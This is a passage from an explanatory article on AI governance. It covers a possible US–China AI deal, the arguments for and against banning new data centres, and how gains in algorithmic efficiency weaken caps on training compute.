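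*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that fixes it in second place, and that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. China could make threats of its own. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist quoted by NDTV, warns that China can restrict exports of rare earths and that US data centres rely on Chinese components. The New Indian Express cites a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints. Cutting the follower's chip supply does not end that situation in the model, but a greater fear of catastrophe does.

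### Banning data centres

A ban on new data centres would be easier to enforce than a ban on research because buildings are visible. Leahy and Alfour, who write for the campaign group ControlAI, want to prohibit superintelligence but oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States. They expect that companies would put the money and talent into better algorithms, run stronger models in the data centres they already have, or build in countries such as the United Arab Emirates. As evidence on algorithms, they cite the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy estimates that it cost about $43,000 then, and an equivalent model now costs about $73. Better chips account for part of this nearly 600-fold fall.

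Faster algorithms would also weaken any cap on computing operations. Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the September bill, and training becomes three times as efficient every year. After two years, a run at the limit would produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to hold capabilities where they were.

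Experience with the chip controls partly supports Leahy and Alfour. Chinese researchers seem to have turned to efficient methods when compute became scarce, but they remained behind. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test ideas at scale to learn which ones work. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI's Anson Ho has argued that there is little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find such improvements faster than those with many. A ban on new data centres would probably slow algorithmic progress too, though by less than it slowed the growth of computing power.

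Leahy and Alfour propose that countries ban superintelligence immediately, even if they act alone, but that limits on chips and data centres wait for an agreement that takes effect once enough countries have joined. Members could then use export controls against a country that built data centres above an agreed size. A company that wanted to move would face the same rules in every member country, and to build anywhere else it would need chips from suppliers in some of those member countries.
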